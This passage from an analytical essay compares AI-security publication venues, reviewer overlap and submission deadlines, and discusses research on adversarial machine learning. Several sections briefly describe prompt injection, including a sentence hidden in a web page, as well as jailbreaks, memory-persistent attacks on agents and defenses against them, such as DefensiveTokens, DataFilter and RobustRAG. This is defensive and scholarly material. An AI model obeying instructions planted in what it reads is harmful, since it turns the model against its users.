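Two case studies showed what the papers were missing. For the first, a security company gave the team data from its phishing detector, which had given uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022 alone. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the team found decades-old tricks. The other case study was of Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that an attacker has to get past. Deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. The final verdict is also delayed, so a spammer cannot easily learn from each attempt.

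The third case was a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and was the last to submit, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Researchers usually judge an attack's efficiency by the number of queries, but a real attacker might well prefer the faster team's approach. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

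Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that threat models should describe whole systems and realistic costs, and that companies and academics should work together more closely. Their title, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", overstates their findings. They found no case involving adversarial examples in a public database of AI incidents, but they admitted in their presentation that they could not yet prove the title's claim. Attackers rarely publish their methods, so the absence of such cases is weak evidence.

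All 88 papers in the survey came from security conferences, where one would expect the most realistic attackers. The survey did not cover NeurIPS or ICML, so its figures are not evidence that research there is further from practice.

Later papers mostly support the claim but add few new observations. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) still reports a "striking absence" of documented harm from gradient-based adversarial examples, and notes that people who fool vision systems tend to do something simple, like wearing a mask. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the argument to network intrusion detection systems. Outsiders can't normally query these systems, and the measurements they use depend on each other, so an attacker can't change one at will. Both papers cite Apruzzese and colleagues for part of their case.

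*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) offers a decent reply. An attacker without gradients could change a file at random, keep whichever version does best and repeat. On this view, gradients only speed up the search for weaknesses that a patient attacker could find anyway, and a defender should want to know about them. But the researchers assumed such an attacker rather than testing one, and random search would presumably take many more attempts.

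### Stanford's Real World AI Security meeting

Conferences can also bring research closer to practice by inviting people who deal with real attacks, whether or not they write papers. Stanford Security Lab's *The Real World AI Security conference 2026* did this over three days in June 2026. It is meant to be held annually and cover the year's most influential results in AI security. A program committee chose the talks, and anyone can nominate a speaker for the next edition.

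Most speakers had half an hour and the five keynote speakers had an hour, compared with the five to seven minutes that S&P planned for each paper in 2026. Another session had five-minute talks without slides. The program from Stanford Security Lab lists 29 longer talks, 18 of which link to a paper. People from companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake, gave seven of the other 11.

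The format helps most with those seven talks. Zhang suggests that published research is short on defenses partly because companies rarely describe the ones they use. Google's speakers presented a layered defense against prompt injection in its office software, and Jerry Wei of Anthropic spoke about deployable defenses against jailbreaks. A company can give such a talk without the experiments, anonymous submission and shared code that USENIX Security expects. But reviewers have not checked a full paper, and other researchers have less to reproduce.

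Two other talks, one by Beliz Kaleli of Palo Alto Networks and one by Giancarlo Pellegrino of the German research center CISPA, covered indirect prompt injection "in the wild". An attacker can hide a sentence in a web page without using gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues' view that real attackers prefer simple methods therefore holds up well, but the practitioners' impression in 2022 that attacks on AI were not much of a problem now looks out of date.

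## How papers and people move between the venues

Authors may submit a paper to only one archival venue at a time, so where they can send it after a rejection depends largely on the order of the deadlines.

### The submission calendar

The dates for the 2025–26 season come from the calls for papers for IEEE S&P, IEEE SaTML and USENIX Security (USENIX, 2026). DLSP's dates are from its 2025 edition, the latest with a published program.

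| Venue | Deadline | Early rejection | Decision | Meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLSP 2025 | February 14, 2025 | none listed | March 14, 2025 | May 2025 |
| S&P 2026, first cycle | June 5, 2025 | July 21, 2025 | September 9, 2025 | May 2026 |
| AISec 2025 | July 3, 2025 | none listed | August 10, 2025 | October 2025 |
| USENIX Security 2026, first cycle | August 26, 2025 | October 7, 2025 | December 4, 2025 | August 2026 |
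| SaTML 2026 | September 24, 2025 | October 29, 2025 | December 10, 2025 | March 2026 |
| S&P 2026, second cycle | November 13, 2025 | January 19, 2026 | March 9, 2026 | May 2026 |
| USENIX Security 2026, second cycle | February 5, 2026 | March 17, 2026 | May 14, 2026 | August 2026 |
| AISec 2026 | July 24, 2026 | none listed | September 9, 2026 | November 2026 |

S&P and USENIX Security also make authors register each paper about a week before the deadline, so the real deadlines are slightly earlier.

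If AISec rejected a paper on August 10, 2025, its authors had nine days to register it for USENIX Security and sixteen to submit it, which is barely enough time to fix anything serious. SaTML's deadline was 45 days away, which left time for another experiment or two. SaTML's rule on attaching earlier reviews, which dates from IEEE's first call in 2022, covers papers rejected by "another conference". It is unclear whether a workshop counts, so attaching the AISec reviews would be the safe choice.

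Submitting a paper to SaTML could mean missing the chance to submit it to S&P. Authors could still register a paper for S&P by November 6 if the SaTML chairs rejected it early, on October 29, but a paper that survived the first round was still under review at SaTML when S&P's deadline passed. According to IEEE, the S&P rule for 2027 bars authors from registering a paper that is under review elsewhere on the registration date, even if the other venue might reject it before the S&P submission deadline.

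After a final rejection from SaTML on December 10, the next big deadline was USENIX Security's in February. If USENIX rejected the paper in May, the authors could submit it to AISec again in July 2026, its fourth submission in just over a year.

Papers also move from the large conferences to the small ones. S&P sent its final rejections on September 9, 15 days before the SaTML deadline, which suited authors who had to wait a year before resubmitting to S&P. Its early rejections, on July 21, came 18 days after the AISec deadline. Authors rejected by SaTML in December used to be able to submit to DLSP in February, if they could cut their paper to six pages.

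AISec's later decision date in 2026 makes it harder to move a paper from there to SaTML. SaTML's last two known deadlines were both in the last week of September. If the next one is on a similar date, authors will have about two weeks after AISec's decision on September 9.

After AISec accepts a paper, its author needs a new result to publish at SaTML or S&P, because both require unpublished work. The author can still post the paper as a preprint, give talks on it, or present it at a non-archival workshop that takes published work.

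### Prompt injection defenses from Berkeley

David Wagner's group at the University of California, Berkeley, published new, related defenses at AISec and SaTML within about five months.

At AISec 2025, Sizhe Chen, Yizhu Wang, Nicholas Carlini, Chawin Sitawarin and Wagner presented DefensiveTokens, one of the four spotlight papers. A language model turns text into tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers. The researchers put a few artificial tokens in front of the input and adjusted only those tokens' numbers to make the model better at ignoring planted instructions. This protected the model about as well as methods that retrain it, and a developer can leave the tokens out when the data is trustworthy.

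DefensiveTokens needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have. DataFilter, the group's defense from SaTML 2026, doesn't need this access because it is a separate model that filters the incoming data. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, 2025) describes training it on simulated attacks.

The near-zero success rate of benchmark attacks against the filter is weaker evidence of security than it seems, because a real attacker may know about the filter and design an attack around it. Carlini and Wagner did this to other defenses in a 2017 AISec paper.

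Chen, Wang and Wagner worked on both papers, but the papers presented separate defenses, so the archival rule was no obstacle. Wang posted the DataFilter preprint on October 22, 2025, four weeks after the SaTML deadline and five days after AISec met.

The group's other papers went to many of the same venues. Two earlier defenses appeared in 2025, StruQ at USENIX Security and SecAlign at CCS. Wagner also co-wrote a second AISec 2025 paper, on detecting jailbreaks as attackers change their methods, and a second SaTML 2026 paper, on RobustRAG, which protects models that look up documents before answering. RobustRAG splits the documents into groups, gets a separate answer from each group, and combines the answers to limit how much a few malicious documents can change the result. For some questions, the researchers could prove a minimum quality for the answer even if the attacker knew how the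 defense worked.

A proof of this kind fits SaTML's interest in verification particularly well. For the other defenses, the choice between a workshop and a conference seems to have depended more on the size of the result and the next deadline than on the subject.

### The ETH Zurich group at DLSP and AISec

Florian Tramèr's group at ETH Zurich presented work in both of DLSP's tracks in 2025. In the archival track, Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Tramèr presented "Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models". Researchers usually test a membership inference attack on a mix of documents from inside and outside the training data. If the two sets differ in some obvious way, such as their dates, a simple rule can tell them apart without using the model. Das and colleagues found that such "blind" rules did better than the published attacks, so the attacks' results on these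 tests were not evidence that they detect membership.

Three members of the group also co-wrote a paper on membership inference that shared DLSP's best paper award, according to IEEE. In the non-archival track, the group presented its abstract on why adversarial machine learning problems are getting harder to solve and evaluate.

Das next appeared at AISec in 2026, as first author of Trojan Hippo Bench, the runner-up benchmark on attacks that persist in an agent's memory. Her co-authors included Tramèr from Zurich and Wagner, Julien Piet and Darya Kaviani from Berkeley. The two groups had previously been at the same venues separately and were now writing a paper together. There is no sign of DLSP in 2026, so AISec may have been the obvious small archival venue for this kind of work, though the program gives no reason for the choice.

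### Shared organizers and speakers

Nicolas Papernot has had a role at nearly every kind of venue in the field. He gave a keynote at AISec in 2018, co-organized the NeurIPS security workshop that year, and later co-founded SaTML. He and Michelle Mazurek now head the program committee list for S&P 2027. The S&P 2027 organizers also based their generative AI policy on SaTML 2026's. Authors must disclose their use of such tools and give a reason for it.

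Konrad Rieck of the Berlin institute BIFOLD reviewed for AISec in 2025 and 2026. Between those two editions, as BIFOLD notes, he chaired the SaTML 2026 program with Rachel Cummings of Columbia University. Lorenzo Cavallaro also reviewed for both AISec editions, gave a keynote at SaTML 2026 and co-wrote one of the two best papers at DLSP 2025. Wagner gave a keynote at DLSP 2025 on research opportunities in AI security. He and Anoop Singhal, another keynote speaker there, later served on the 2026 committee of SAGAI, the workshop on AI agents at S&P.

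### How many reviewers the venues share

Prominent people get invited everywhere, so their careers say little about the several hundred others who review the papers. The published committee lists are a better test. AISec listed 124 reviewers for 2025, DLSP 27 for 2025 and SaTML 125 for 2026. Matching the lists by name, ignoring accents and leaving out chairs and steering committees, gives the following overlaps:

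| Committees | Names in common | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AISec 2025 and SaTML 2026 | 23 | 19% of AISec's reviewers |
| DLSP 2025 and SaTML 2026 | 5 | 19% of DLSP's reviewers |
| AISec 2025 and DLSP 2025 | 2 | 7% of DLSP's reviewers |
| All three | 1 | |
| AISec 2025 and AISec 2026, for comparison | 55 | 44% of AISec's 2025 reviewers |

One of the 23 matches is uncertain because the two lists give different universities for Han Wang, so the name may refer to two people. Rieck and Lea Schönherr, who reviewed for AISec in 2025, do not count toward the 23 because they chaired SaTML.

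AISec kept fewer than half of its own reviewers from one year to the next, so sharing 19% with SaTML is a fairly strong connection. AISec and DLSP had only Pavel Laskov and Tianhao Wang in common. DLSP's committee was so small that a 19% share would have meant only five people, and the difference between two and five could easily be chance.

Geography may explain some of it. According to the affiliations in AISec's list, 18 of the 23 people who reviewed for both AISec and SaTML worked in Europe, compared with three of DLSP's 27 reviewers. SaTML met in Munich in 2026, and a program chair and both general chairs were based in Germany. They probably recruited many colleagues from nearby, so SaTML's overlap with AISec may well be smaller in other years.

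The three lists contain 247 different names, and only 28 of these, about one in nine, appear on more than one list. A core group of people organize, review and speak at several venues, but a much larger number reviewed for only one that season.

### The Dagstuhl seminar of 2022

Laskov, the only person on all three committees, had organized a seminar with Battista Biggio, Carlini and Rieck in July 2022 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German center where invited computer scientists spend a week discussing one subject. *Security of Machine Learning*, by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, describes the seminar as an attempt to bring together researchers from machine learning and information security. Papernot had announced SaTML two months before the seminar, with much the same aim.

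The seminar's talks and working groups involved 19 named people. Seven of them reviewed for AISec in 2025 and also reviewed for or chaired SaTML 2026. An eighth, Maura Pintor, was an AISec chair in 2025. Two of the 19, Laskov and Kevin Roundy, reviewed for DLSP. Like the reviewers in the count, the seminar group had closer ties to AISec and SaTML than to DLSP.

It was also where the remark that "real attackers guess" led to the position paper on gradients. A working group with Giovanni Apruzzese and Vitaly Shmatikov discussed why researchers keep attacking the same old benchmark datasets. Getting permission to test a company's system can take months, and testing without permission can cause legal trouble. Once the company fixes the flaw, other researchers can no longer reproduce the attack or try to improve on it, so they rarely cite the paper, and the more realistic study does less for a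 researcher's career.

Apruzzese also gave what he called a "very informal" talk about peer review. He complained that reviews were sometimes superficial and that reviewers were harder on datasets they did not know. His example was a paper he had written with Laskov and two others about attacks on machine learning in 5G networks. Top security conferences rejected it four times, each time partly because reviewers thought it lacked details about the datasets. Apruzzese said the details were in the appendix, which apparently no reviewer had read. A journal eventually published the paper.

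This is an author's account of his own rejections, and the reviewers might describe them differently. Current rules at AISec, S&P and USENIX Security do not require reviewers to read appendices, so reviewers could miss details there without being careless. But his broader point is plausible. Authors who collect more realistic data have to use some of their limited pages to describe it, which authors who use a famous dataset can skip.

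### Whether several venues are a good thing

Apruzzese's paper is a decent argument for having several places to publish. If four committees can reject a paper that a journal then accepts, some rejections probably depend on who reviews it, and a second venue provides different reviewers. Of the 125 people on SaTML's 2026 committee, 102 had not reviewed for AISec in 2025, so a paper that moved from AISec to SaTML was likely to get mostly new reviewers. The S&P rule against resubmitting for a year would also be much harsher if authors had nowhere else to submit.

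The main drawback of resubmission is repeated reviewing. A paper that goes from AISec to SaTML, then to USENIX Security and back to AISec, needs four sets of reviewers, most of whom start from the beginning. SaTML reduces this repetition with its early rejections and its rule on attaching earlier reviews. But if other venues copied that rule, each new committee could see the same unfair criticism of a paper like Apruzzese's.

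Having several venues may also encourage authors to divide one project into many small papers. ICML's organizers warned in 2026 about "thinly sliced contributions" and said generative AI was making the problem worse. When judging a paper, they now treat an author's other submissions to that year's ICML as prior work. The rule doesn't cover an author who sends one slice to ICML, another to AISec and a third to SaTML. Those venues forbid substantial overlap, but a thin slice with one new experiment might pass.

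Closing the smaller venues would probably not reduce reviewing much. S&P alone rejected more than 1,700 papers for 2026, and most of their authors presumably submitted them elsewhere. With fewer venues, they would send the same papers to the large conferences, where reviewing takes longer and fewer reviewers specialize in attacks on machine learning.

Preprints make papers scattered across venues easier to find than they were when people read printed proceedings. The Berkeley defenses are spread across AISec, SaTML, USENIX Security and CCS, but the DataFilter preprint was online five months before the SaTML talk. Readers still have to work out how much checking each paper received. An AISec paper and a SaTML paper can look much alike in a search result, even though only the SaTML authors had a chance to answer their reviewers.
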